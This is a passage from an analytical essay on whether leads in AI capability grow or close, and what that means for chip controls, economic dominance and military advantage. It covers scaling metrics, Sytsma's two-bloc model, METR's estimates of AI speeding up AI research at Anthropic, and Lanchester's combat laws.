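Very few useful measures rise that slowly. With base-10 logarithms, log log C goes from 1 to 2 only when C goes from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰. In practice, any unbounded measure that people report is almost certainly mighty.

The same ability often has a meek measure, on which the gap closes, and a mighty one, on which it widens. The percentage of benchmark questions a model answers correctly is meek. The number of nines in its reliability (90%, 99%, 99.9%) is mighty, because each extra nine takes the same multiple of compute as the last. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is also mighty if its scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, as Ho and colleagues assume in their main model. The gap between a developer with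 a fixed budget and the leaders would then grow by the same number of points each year, even while the developer's benchmark percentages caught up.

The choice of metric has misled researchers before. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* describes work by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, who argued that larger models only seemed to gain abilities unpredictably because of the metrics researchers had chosen.

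### The same models, opposite verdicts

This example is an illustration, not a forecast. Both developers start with models that make a mistake on 10% of steps. The error rate is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.154, an exponent from a 2022 study of language models, so halving the error rate takes about 90 times the compute. Effective compute grows fourfold a year for the follower and 12-fold for the leader, close to the rates that Fogelson and colleagues use.

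Task length here means the number of steps a model can complete in a row with a 50% chance of making no mistake. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the formula:

task length = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(1 − error rate)

When errors are rare, halving the error rate doubles the task length.

| Year | Follower's error rate | Leader's error rate | Gap in percentage points | Follower's task length | Leader's task length | Ratio of lengths |
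|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 0 | 7 steps | 7 steps | 1 |
| 3.5 | 4.7% | 2.6% | 2.1 | 14 steps | 26 steps | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.2% | 0.2% | 1.0 | 58 steps | 318 steps | 5.5 |
| 20 | 0.14% | 0.005% | 0.1 | 495 steps | 14,600 steps | 29.5 |

The gap in error rates peaks after about three and a half years and has almost disappeared by year 20, but the ratio of task lengths keeps growing.

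The lag in time grows as well. In year 10, the follower has as much effective compute as the leader had after 5.6 years, so it is 4.4 years behind. By year 20, it is almost nine years behind. This lag depends only on compute, so it is the same for meek and mighty measures. The follower can therefore be within a percentage point of the leader while falling further behind in time every year.

Fogelson and colleagues make a similar comparison with data from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR's time horizon for a model is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model should complete half the time. With the constants they use, the leader's advantage in success rate peaks at about 10 percentage points on four-minute tasks, in early 2025. On one-hour tasks it peaks at about 34 points in late 2026, and on four-hour tasks at about 47 points around the start of 2028. The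 gap in time horizon grows throughout. They call these stylised estimates, and leading models have since improved faster than the trend they assumed, so the peaks would come earlier. The gap on benchmarks of easy tasks can therefore be closing while the gap on harder benchmarks is still widening.

The task-length formula assumes that every step is equally risky and that one mistake ruins the task, whereas real agents can notice and fix mistakes. Sinha and colleagues also found that models became more likely to make mistakes after seeing their own earlier errors, although reasoning models did not. They tested models by having them keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list. In 2025, GPT-5 could complete over 2,100 steps, while the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, could complete 432. If each succeeded half the time at those lengths, the formula gives error rates of roughly 0.03% and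 0.16% per step, a difference that an ordinary benchmark could hardly detect.

A measure without an upper limit can still run out of tasks that are hard enough. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure. Ratios of task length are also hard to interpret. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. So a fivefold lead in task length doesn't correspond to a fixed lead in ability.

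### When rank decides the reward

Some rewards depend only on who is better, not by how much. If a government gives a contract to the model with the highest score, a lead of 0.1 points is worth as much as a lead of 20. Fogelson and colleagues say that their framework doesn't cover such rewards, because a rank depends on every competitor's ability and can flip after a tiny improvement. They point out that the leader could keep winning even as scores converge, because it would still be slightly ahead.

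That requires a contest precise enough to detect the difference. In year 20 of the example, the follower would complete a 100-step test without a mistake 87% of the time, and the leader nearly always would. Most of these tests would end in a tie, so the buyer would have to choose on price or something else. On a 10,000-step test, the follower would make about 14 mistakes and the leader usually one or none, so the leader would win almost every time.

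Gundlach and colleagues calculate that an ideal judge needs about 2.65 ÷ (loss gap) tokens to tell with 95% confidence which of two models predicts text better. A gap of 0.1 takes about 27 tokens and a gap of 0.001 takes about 2,650. They treat this as a sign that the models become practically indistinguishable as the gap shrinks. But a bank that runs millions of requests a day would process 2,650 tokens almost immediately, so a gap that small is hard to detect only for someone who uses the models very little.

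In a head-to-head contest, the difficulty depends on the opponent's strength, and both sides keep getting stronger. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 models to play the board game Hex and found that a model with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time. He noted that the odds would be the same if each player drew random numbers, with the number of draws proportional to its compute, and the highest number won. Under that rule, a leader that starts with the same compute as its follower and triples its relative compute each year would win 75% of games after one year, 90% after two and 96% after three. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, show that as long as Elo rating (the standard score for games) rises by the same amount each time compute doubles, playing strength itself grows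 as a power of compute.

In Hex, the pattern ends at perfect play, which Jones's best models reached on boards of up to nine by nine. Once both players play perfectly, extra compute helps neither of them. War and business are far more complicated than Hex, and if a perfect strategy exists for either, nobody is close to it.

Greater capability stops helping against a fixed opponent once it is enough to win reliably. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so a stronger engine is no more useful against humans, though it still helps against other engines. A small lead may therefore matter much more in a contest between two AI-equipped rivals than in a task whose difficulty stays the same.

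### How far the assumptions hold

Followers may gain less from better algorithms than the framework assumes. An earlier study estimated that algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the main innovations on small models. Even after adding others' estimates for some innovations they hadn't tested, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain. They attribute most of the rest to innovations that help more in larger training runs, above all the transformer, the design behind today's language models. For a run of 10¹⁶ operations, tiny by current standards, the gain over a decade might be only 20-fold.

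With progress that slow, the follower's effective compute in the example would grow by a factor of 1.9 a year instead of four. The error gap would peak at about 4.6 points after nearly five years and take 23 years instead of ten to fall back to one point. This is an extreme case, because no serious rival trains models that small, and the estimates for large runs are extrapolated from small ones.

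Leaders can also keep their discoveries secret. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) tries to separate the effects of compute, shared progress and company-specific methods, using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Shared progress made compute 7.5 times as effective in under two years, which is at least as fast as the framework assumes. Company-specific methods mattered most for small models, where some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance. The study excludes reasoning models and relies on outside estimates of the compute used to train several of the largest models, although leaving those models out didn't change its main conclusions. Thompson co-wrote all the MIT papers discussed here, so they aren't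 independent checks on one another.

Fogelson and colleagues reply that slower shared progress only postpones convergence. As long as the follower's effective compute keeps growing exponentially, however slowly, the follower will eventually approach any upper limit. That is correct, but it may take decades.

The assumption about spending is less realistic, because the leader's spending can keep growing exponentially only if its revenue keeps up. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the same measures stay meek or mighty if both developers' compute grows as a power of time instead, but convergence takes longer. If the leader's spending stopped growing after year 5 of the example, both developers would then improve at the same rate, and the ratio of task lengths would stay at about 2.3.

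Serious rivals don't have fixed budgets either. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If a follower always had a tenth of the leader's effective compute, and both companies' effective compute grew 12-fold a year, the follower would stay about 11 months behind and the leader's task length would stay 1.4 times the follower's. Evaluators measure lags of two to eight months between American and Chinese models, which is much closer to this constant lag than to the fixed-budget example, where the lag grows by over five months every year. Distillation and other copying, which the framework leaves out, might explain the remaining difference.

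People who run models without training their own should catch up sooner. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the size of model a user can run on a fixed budget grows at least ninefold a year. Training a model ten times as large takes about 100 times the compute, so cheaper inference does a lot to narrow the gap. In their data, the best models costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens quickly closed in on the best models at any price. But cheaper inference helps these users catch up only if someone sells or publishes the frontier models.

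This is little help in predicting the next five years, because a gap on a meek measure has to widen before it can close. The timing also depends heavily on the exponent. Published estimates for language models range from 0.154 down to about 0.09. In the example, the gap would peak after three and a half years with the highest estimate and almost six with the lowest. With an older estimate of 0.057, it would peak after more than nine years. A smaller exponent also slows the growth in the ratio of task lengths. At 0.093, the ratio would reach about 2.8 after ten years.

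The original argument is about models that learn to imitate human text, which contains a limited number of skills. Newer training methods such as reinforcement learning and synthetic data can teach a model skills that the text doesn't contain, and Gundlach and colleagues are uncertain whether their conclusion still holds for models trained this way.

### Delay or a lasting gap from chip controls

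In this framework, limits on chip exports work by slowing the growth of the follower's effective compute. If they stopped the follower in the example from getting any better hardware, it would improve only through algorithms, and its effective compute would grow about 2.9-fold a year instead of fourfold.

If a job becomes worthwhile once a model makes mistakes on no more than 1% of steps, the leader reaches that error rate in year 6. The follower reaches it in year 11 without controls and in year 14 with them. The controls delay the follower by about three and a half years, after which both countries can do the job. If the job requires an error rate of 0.1%, the delay is almost seven years.

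Now suppose the side that can complete the longer project has the advantage. In year 10, the controls reduce the follower's task length from 58 steps to 35, while the leader's stays at 318. The leader's tasks are then about nine times as long as the follower's, instead of five and a half, and the ratio grows faster every year. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that controls only delay a rival in gaining bounded abilities but can sustain a gap in unbounded ones.

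Mertens and colleagues found that compute matters most at the frontier, so chip controls should hurt a rival most there. But they also found that the compute needed to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, fell 50-fold among major developers during their study, and almost 8,000-fold when they included smaller ones. Chip limits that keep an ability out of a rival's reach today may not do so in a few years. If a government wants to prevent any spread of a dangerous ability, chip limits alone may be too weak. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that it might also have to regulate data, algorithms or research breakthroughs.

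A delay can still be useful for abilities that become dangerous at a fixed threshold, such as reproducing a known software flaw, if defenders use the time to fix the flaw. But a government that judged its controls by benchmark percentages might see the scores converge, conclude that the controls had failed, and lift them, even though they still limited the length of the projects its rival's models could complete.

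## When a lead feeds on itself

A lead in AI can speed up the leader's progress, for example when its better models do more of its research. It also gives followers something to copy. The simplest model of these two effects has one equation. If g is the natural logarithm of the ratio between leader and follower, then

yearly change in g = (r − c) × g

where r is the rate at which the lead reinforces itself and c is the rate at which followers catch up. For a 10% lead, g starts at ln 1.1, or about 0.095, and after t years it is 0.095 × e^((r − c) × t).

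| Net rate (r − c) | Lead at the start | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | 10% | 19% | 53% | 578% (nearly sevenfold) |
| +0.05 | 10% | 11% | 13% | 17% |
| −0.05 | 10% | 9% | 8% | 6% |
| −0.3 | 10% | 5% | 2% | 0.5% |

The sign of the net rate matters more than the size of the initial lead. After ten years, a 1% lead at a net rate of +0.3 has grown to 22%, while a 50% lead at −0.3 has shrunk to 2%. When the rate is close to zero, though, the sign can take decades to make much difference.

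In this model, the leader's growth advantage increases as the gap widens. At +0.3, the leader outgrows the follower by about 3% in the first year and by 64% in the tenth.

### Sytsma's model of two blocs

Sytsma's RAND study of February 2026, which introduced the idea of a decisive economic advantage, splits the single gap into several that feed one another. A leading bloc and a following bloc each produce one good:

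output = K^α × (X × L)^(1 − α)

K is capital such as buildings and machines, X is the quality of the bloc's technology, L is labour, and α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. He assumes that AGI can replace a human worker at any task, so L is the number of people plus the number of AI agents, with each agent counting as η people. A bloc with one agent per person and an η of 4 has five times as much labour as it would without AI.

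Taking logarithms turns the ratios between the blocs into differences. Δx is the leader's advantage in technology, Δz in deployment (how much AI labour it uses per person), Δh in hardware, Δκ in capital per person and Δy in income per person. A gap of 0.1 is a lead of about 10%, a gap of 0.7 is about twofold, and a gap of 4.6 is a hundredfold. The income gap follows from the others:

Δy = α × Δκ + (1 − α) × (Δx + Δz)

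The gaps in technology, deployment and hardware change each year as follows:

change in Δx = φ + λx × Δx + β × (the smaller of Δz and Δh)

change in Δz = ξ + ρ × Δx + λz × Δz − τ × (Δz − Δh, if that is positive)

change in Δh = ψ + μ × Δy + λh × Δh

In the term λx, λ plays the same role as r − c in the simple model. If λ is positive, a technology lead grows by itself, and if λ is −0.14, the lead halves every five years. The lead also grows through β, because a bloc that uses more AI learns more from it. Only AI that is running counts, so a bloc with too few chips learns less.

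Better technology encourages wider use (ρ), a shortage of chips limits that use (τ), and extra income pays for more hardware (μ). The leader's head start is φ in technology, ξ in deployment and ψ in hardware. This head start lasts 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fades.

| Symbol | What it measures | Range | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| λx | Self-reinforcement (+) or fading (−) of a technology lead | −0.30 to 0.50 | How fast research loses its value; forecasts of automated AI research |
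| λz | Fading of a deployment lead | −0.36 to −0.09 | The spread of smartphones |
| λh | Fading of a hardware lead | −0.37 to −0.10 | Building times for chip factories and data centres |
| β | Learning from deployment | 0 to 1 | No data |
| ρ | Extra deployment from better technology | 0 to 1 | No data |
| τ | Braking effect of scarce hardware | 0.1 to 0.9 | No data |
| μ | Investment of extra income in hardware | 0.003 to 0.10 | From current cloud spending to wartime mobilisation |
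| η | People replaced by one AI agent | 1 to 16 | Four times the working hours, at up to four times the efficiency |
| φ, ξ, ψ | Head start | 0 to 1 each | No data |

Capital can adjust in two ways. If investors respond quickly and both blocs pay the same for capital, Δκ rises at once to Δx + Δz, and the whole lead shows up in income. If they respond slowly, capital follows income with a delay:

change in Δκ = δ × (Δy − Δκ)

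where δ is the rate at which capital wears out, 7% to 12% a year.

### Where the lead tips

Sytsma considers four cases, combining fast or slow capital with plentiful or scarce hardware, and works out when a lead fades in each once the head start is over.

| | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Fast capital | Fades if λx + λz < 0 and λx × λz > β × ρ | Fades if λz < τ, λx + λh + μ < 0 and λx × (λh + μ) > β × μ |
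| Slow capital | Same conditions, but the income gap opens more slowly | Similar forces, but with an extra delay and no simple formula |

When hardware is plentiful, λx × λz measures how quickly leads in technology and deployment fade, and β × ρ measures how strongly each lead increases the other. If β × ρ is larger, the overall lead grows even though each part of it would fade on its own. Slow capital delays this growth but can't prevent it.

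In one of Sytsma's scenarios, scarce hardware causes a lead to fade when it would otherwise grow. All three leads fade at 0.15 a year, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. If hardware is plentiful, the feedback term (0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08) exceeds the fading term (0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225), so the lead grows, eventually at a net rate of about 0.13 a year. If hardware is scarce, the feedback term (0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01) is smaller than the fading term (0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015), so the lead fades at about 0.02 a year.

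If the leader puts twice as much of its extra income into hardware, so that μ is 0.10, the lead grows again, at about +0.05. Scarce chips had slowed the leader, but they now protect its position because the follower has too little income to buy as many. Sytsma calls this the hardware moat. In this scenario, the lead starts to grow instead of shrink when μ passes about 0.064.

If λx is positive, the lead grows in all four cases, whatever values the other parameters take within Sytsma's ranges. The other feedbacks determine the outcome only when technology leads tend to fade.

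### What 4,000 simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, picking the uncertain values at random from their ranges. He counted how many ended with the leader at least 100 times as rich as the follower. If the blocs start equally rich, a gap that large requires a growth advantage of about 26 percentage points a year.

| Head start | 100-fold gap, fast capital | 100-fold gap, slow capital |
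|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

A longer head start makes an extreme gap more common but hardly affects whether the lead fades. The lead faded in 20% to 24% of runs in every row. In the remaining runs, the lead was growing but hadn't reached 100-fold, and the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

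Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% had a positive λx, meaning that the leader's AI sped up its own progress. The other 82 reached it through accumulation alone. The main driver was reinvesting income in hardware in 80 of these, and the loop between deployment and learning in the other two. That loop rarely lasts because wider deployment soon leads to a shortage of chips. The median time to a 100-fold gap was about 10 years with self-improving AI and 14.5 years without it, according to Sytsma's essay on the study.

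Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. In "full-stack denial", the follower slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware. In "ecosystem containment", it keeps the leader's AI out of other markets.

| Follower's response | Strength | 100-fold gap averted, self-improving AI | 100-fold gap averted, accumulation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
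| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 1% | 19% |

The contrast in the strong version depends partly on how Sytsma defines strong denial, which lowers λx by only 0.06. Since λx can be as high as 0.5, it stays positive in most cases of self-improvement. A policy that cut λx by 0.3 would do much better, if one could be found. It is also hard to see how a bloc with a fifth of its rival's income could restrict the rival's access to chips. In today's chip controls, the leader restricts a follower.

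Sytsma concludes that early action may matter more than forceful action. That fits the runs with self-improving AI, where strong denial averts about a quarter of the extreme gaps if the follower acts early enough. It fits the accumulation runs less well, because strong denial works about equally well there over a range of early starting points, and at a fivefold gap it averts three times as many extreme gaps as weak denial.

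### Why half the runs doesn't mean a 50% chance

Sytsma doesn't present these shares as forecasts, and they depend heavily on the ranges he chose. He draws λx uniformly between −0.30 and 0.50, so 62.5% of the draws are positive, and every positive draw produces a growing lead. But nobody has shown that a lead is more likely to reinforce itself than to fade. He also draws each value independently, although AI research that is easy to automate may also be easy to copy.

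A reader can partly correct for this. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of them (78%) reached a 100-fold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, 82 did (about 5%). Someone who gives self-reinforcement a 10% chance would therefore expect an extreme gap in about 13% of cases, and someone who gives it a 90% chance would expect one in about 70%. These figures still assume that Sytsma's other ranges are right.

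The model has only two blocs, so no third country can sell chips to the follower or join it in an alliance. It measures income but does not cover whether income turns into military power. It also assumes that nobody loses control of AGI and that each feedback stays equally strong over time. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster as the gap widened, a lead that would otherwise grow forever would level off at a large size.

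He treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour, so adding AI always raises output and people are never a bottleneck. In an appendix he relaxes this assumption and finds that a decisive economic advantage is still possible, though its speed and size change. While people still do much of the work, extra AI agents add less to income, and the feedback loops that run through deployment weaken.

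The study is most useful for showing which numbers matter, and λx matters far more than any other.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Nobody can measure λx directly. Researchers can try to measure how much AI speeds up AI research, but this is difficult. In an early-2025 trial by METR, open-source programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) reported that a repeat of the trial gave an unreliable result, mainly because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.

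Surveys have similar problems. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its size and wording, and partly because people are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work.

Output is easier to count. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what this means for research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic formula gives

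speed-up of researchers = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The result hardly depends on how easily coding and other work can substitute for each other, but it does change if the new code is worth less than the old. New code could be worth less because AI may write longer code for the same job, and because researchers now build things they would not have bothered to write by hand. Kwa settled on about 2.5, though some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions.

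Research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa used a rule of thumb from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

With the same compute, researchers who work 2.8 times as fast make progress only 1.8 times as fast. To double the pace of progress, they would have to work 3.5 times as fast.

The most direct evidence comes from METR staff who examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, ending in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on the company's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but called this judgment very uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*,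 reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation. This answers a doubt Todd had raised in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that Anthropic's Mythos model might owe its strength to an unusually large increase in compute.

The estimate is still shaky. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers, which may be easier for AI to speed up than the rest of research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative,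 which Anthropic said could help other developers.

Anthropic's own statements have moved the same way. In April 2026 it said that AI was well short of doubling the company's pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said publicly in August that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2", but wrote in the private version of the same report that it was plausible the company had passed that mark. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

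If the pace of AI progress doubles, researchers are probably working much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives three reasons. Part of a model's improvement comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't speed up, so for the overall pace to double, the researchers' contribution has to grow two to three times as fast as before. If experiments matter about as much as labour, researchers have to work four to nine times as fast to achieve that. And as they use up the easy ideas, they need a still larger speed-up to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates a speed-up of about tenfold, close to the 12-fold that Anthropic's staff report informally.

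Cotra's tenfold estimate is far above Kwa's 2.5. Kwa considered only coding and used data from several months earlier, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Cotra works backwards from progress to labour, so any error in METR's estimate gets larger at each step. If the true acceleration is 1.4, researchers may be only a few times as fast.

### A software intelligence explosion

If AI does most AI research, better software could produce more research, which could lead to still better software, even without more chips. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought examined this possibility, called a software intelligence explosion, in 2025. According to Sytsma's report of their figures, better software was already doubling effective compute about every six months, and automating AI research could plausibly make that progress three to six times as fast.

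Sytsma based the top of his range for λx on this work. He took a fourfold speed-up, assumed that half of software progress matters for the wider economy, and assumed that a quarter of the leader's gain survives copying:

λx ≈ 0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.5

The 1.4 is the yearly growth rate that corresponds to doubling every six months. The formula gives the speed at which the technology gap widens, whereas λx is that speed divided by the size of the gap. The two are equal only when Δx is 1, which is a 2.7-fold lead. The model therefore understates the effect of a fourfold speed-up for smaller leads and overstates it for larger ones.

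An explosion requires progress to keep speeding up, and whether it does depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last. Suppose each doubling of software quality also doubles the amount of research AI can do, but the next doubling takes 1.6 times as much research. The next doubling then takes 1.6 ÷ 2, or 80%, as long. If the first takes 6 months, the next two take 4.8 and 3.8 months, and in theory an infinite number of doublings would fit into 30 months, though in practice something would stop the process before then. If each doubling instead takes 2.5 times as much research as the last, each takes 25% longer than the one before, so there is no explosion.

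### Experiments as the bottleneck

The main objection is that AI researchers have to test their ideas, and large tests need chips. A thousand brilliant researchers with one small cluster would spend most of their time waiting for results. Under Greenblatt's rule, doubling research labour with the same chips raises the pace only 1.46-fold. In the example where each doubling of software takes 1.6 times as much research, the doublings then get 9% slower each time, not 20% faster. So a bottleneck of this size could prevent an explosion even if each doubling of software made AI researchers twice as productive.

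Greenblatt's rule is mild, because enough extra labour can still make up for a shortage of chips. If labour and chips are harder to substitute, progress has a ceiling. An example of a stricter rule is

pace of progress = 1 ÷ (0.55 ÷ labour + 0.45 ÷ compute)

| Speed-up of research labour | Pace under Greenblatt's rule | Pace under the stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
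| 100 | 12.6 | 2.2 |

A doubled pace at Anthropic fits either rule. It could come from researchers who are 3.5 times as fast and have plenty of room to improve, or from researchers who are ten times as fast and can hardly raise the pace any further. Cotra explains a tenfold speed-up differently, by arguing that ideas are getting harder to find.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This counts against the stricter rule, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successor. Anthropic says it hasn't reached that point.)

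The supply of chips isn't fixed either. Kwa estimates that compute triples each year, which under Greenblatt's rule makes research 1.6 times as fast each year even without better AI. But a follower with enough money can buy chips too. If experiments are the bottleneck, a small lead in models reinforces itself only weakly, and a large lead in chips matters more.

### From a faster leader to a growing lead

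METR's estimate covers one company. For the gap to compound, AI has to speed up the leader's research more than the follower's, and by enough to outweigh what the follower gains by copying the leader.

A rough calculation shows how close this might be. Call the progress a developer made in a year, before AI helped much, one "old-pace year". Suppose a developer's pace doubles after two old-pace years of progress, one simple reading of METR's main estimate. A follower one old-pace year behind then works at 1.5 times the old pace while the leader works at twice. The gap widens by half an old-pace year every year, so the reinforcement rate is about 0.5. If copying closes 30% of the gap a year, the fastest rate in Sytsma's range, the net rate is +0.2.

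With the lower estimate of 1.4, the pace rises by 40% over 1.4 old-pace years, so the reinforcement rate is about 0.29 and the net rate is close to zero. METR's range of estimates is therefore consistent with both a lead that compounds and one that roughly holds steady. Slower copying would favour the leader, and a bottleneck in experiments would favour the follower.

The calculation also assumes that each developer uses only its own models. A follower that can rent the leader's newest public model gets much of the same speed-up. The leader's remaining advantage then depends on how long it keeps new models to itself, not on how far behind the follower's own models are. Keeping them private can still widen the gap, but the gap doesn't grow faster as it widens.

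### Signs that the system has tipped

A doubled pace at one company isn't enough to show that its lead feeds on itself. These measurements would say more:

| Measurement | If the lead feeds on itself | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's pace over several generations of models, after allowing for compute | Keeps rising, say from 2 to 3 to 5 times the old pace | Rises once and levels off |
| AI's speed-up of research at a close follower | Stays well below the leader's | Matches the leader's a few months later |
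| Gap in points between the best internal models | Widens faster the larger it gets | Settles or shrinks |
| Progress when researchers get faster but chips don't increase | Rises nearly in step | Barely changes while experiments queue |
| Leader's share of the world's AI chips | Rises as its AI income grows | Stays level because followers raise money elsewhere |

The comparison with a close follower matters most, because every other sign of faster research could appear at all the leading companies at once, and then the whole frontier would speed up without any company pulling away. Making that comparison would require something like METR's assessment at two or more competing companies, repeated every few months. The chip shares are a test of a different route, since the hardware moat could widen a lead even if followers' models kept up.

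Early signs that a lead is feeding on itself would be easy to miss. In the simple model, a 10% lead grows to only 19% after two years at a net rate of +0.3, and falls to 5% at −0.3. A careful evaluator could tell these outcomes apart in revenue data, but in benchmark scores a single new release can move the gap by as much. Sytsma warns that a follower who waits for certainty may respond too late. However, a follower who responds to every jump in the leader's scores will spend heavily on countering leads that would have faded anyway.

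Outsiders would probably notice a lasting acceleration later than the companies themselves. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as one jump, with Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. The case for a lasting acceleration is much stronger when the unreleased models' scores are included.

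## Whether a model lead becomes military advantage

A slightly better AI model adds little in military tasks where many other things affect the result, such as an air battle or the supply of an army. It can add a great deal in tasks that either succeed or fail, such as breaking into a well-protected computer network or reading an enemy's coded messages. A country that is a few months ahead may succeed at these where its rival fails, at least until the rival catches up or the target improves its defences.

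### What a 10% edge is worth in battle

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of combat that analysts still use. Suppose Red has R units and Blue has B, and every unit can fire at any enemy. Each Red unit destroys r enemies an hour and each Blue unit destroys b:

Red's losses per hour = b × B

Blue's losses per hour = r × R

Under Lanchester's square law, a force's strength is the quality of its units multiplied by the square of their number, which is r × R² for Red and b × B² for Blue. As the two sides fight, both strengths fall at the same rate, so the difference between them stays constant. If Red's strength is larger at the start, Blue runs out of units first. Numbers matter so much because extra units both add firepower and spread the enemy's fire over more targets.

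If Red's units are 10% better, Blue can make up for it with about 5% more units (√1.1 ≈ 1.05), or 105 against Red's 100.

Quality counts for more in some kinds of fighting than in direct fire. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) applies the square law to direct fire and a linear law to ancient hand-to-hand combat and modern indirect fire, such as artillery. Under the linear law, strength is quality multiplied by number, so a side needs 10% more units to cancel a 10% edge in quality.

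| Red's quality compared with Blue's | Extra units Blue needs, square law | Extra units Blue needs, linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 10% better | 5% | 10% |
| 50% better | 22% | 50% |
| Twice as good | 41% | 100% |
| Nine times as good | 200% | 800% |

If two sides have 100 units each and one side's units are 10% more effective, the square law predicts that this side will destroy the other and have 30 units left. But armies are rarely that evenly matched, and the weaker side would need only five more units for a draw. The law also leaves out reinforcements, weather, mistakes, intelligence and luck, any of which could matter more than a 10% edge.

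It is also unclear how much a newer AI model improves a weapon. A six-month lead on benchmarks might make a drone 10% more lethal, or make no difference because a much simpler program already guides the drone well enough.

### RAND's four competitions

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND study, divides warfare into four contests. The researchers ask whether many cheap weapons beat a few excellent ones, whether forces can stay hidden from an enemy that is searching for them, how much headquarters should decide for units in the field, and whether attackers or defenders have the upper hand in computer networks.

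The study uses Lanchester's square law to weigh quantity against quality. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable*, it estimates that Germany's Me 262 jet fighter was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang in 1945, so under that law three times as many Mustangs could match a force of Me 262s. The researchers think this is probably about as large as a quality advantage gets against a sophisticated opponent.

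ScienceBlog also describes a battle between 300 autonomous jets and 950 simpler drones. If each jet is nine times as lethal as a drone, the jets' strength is 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones' is 950² = 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left. The study estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter. At that price, the 950 drones would cost about a third less than 300 J-20s.

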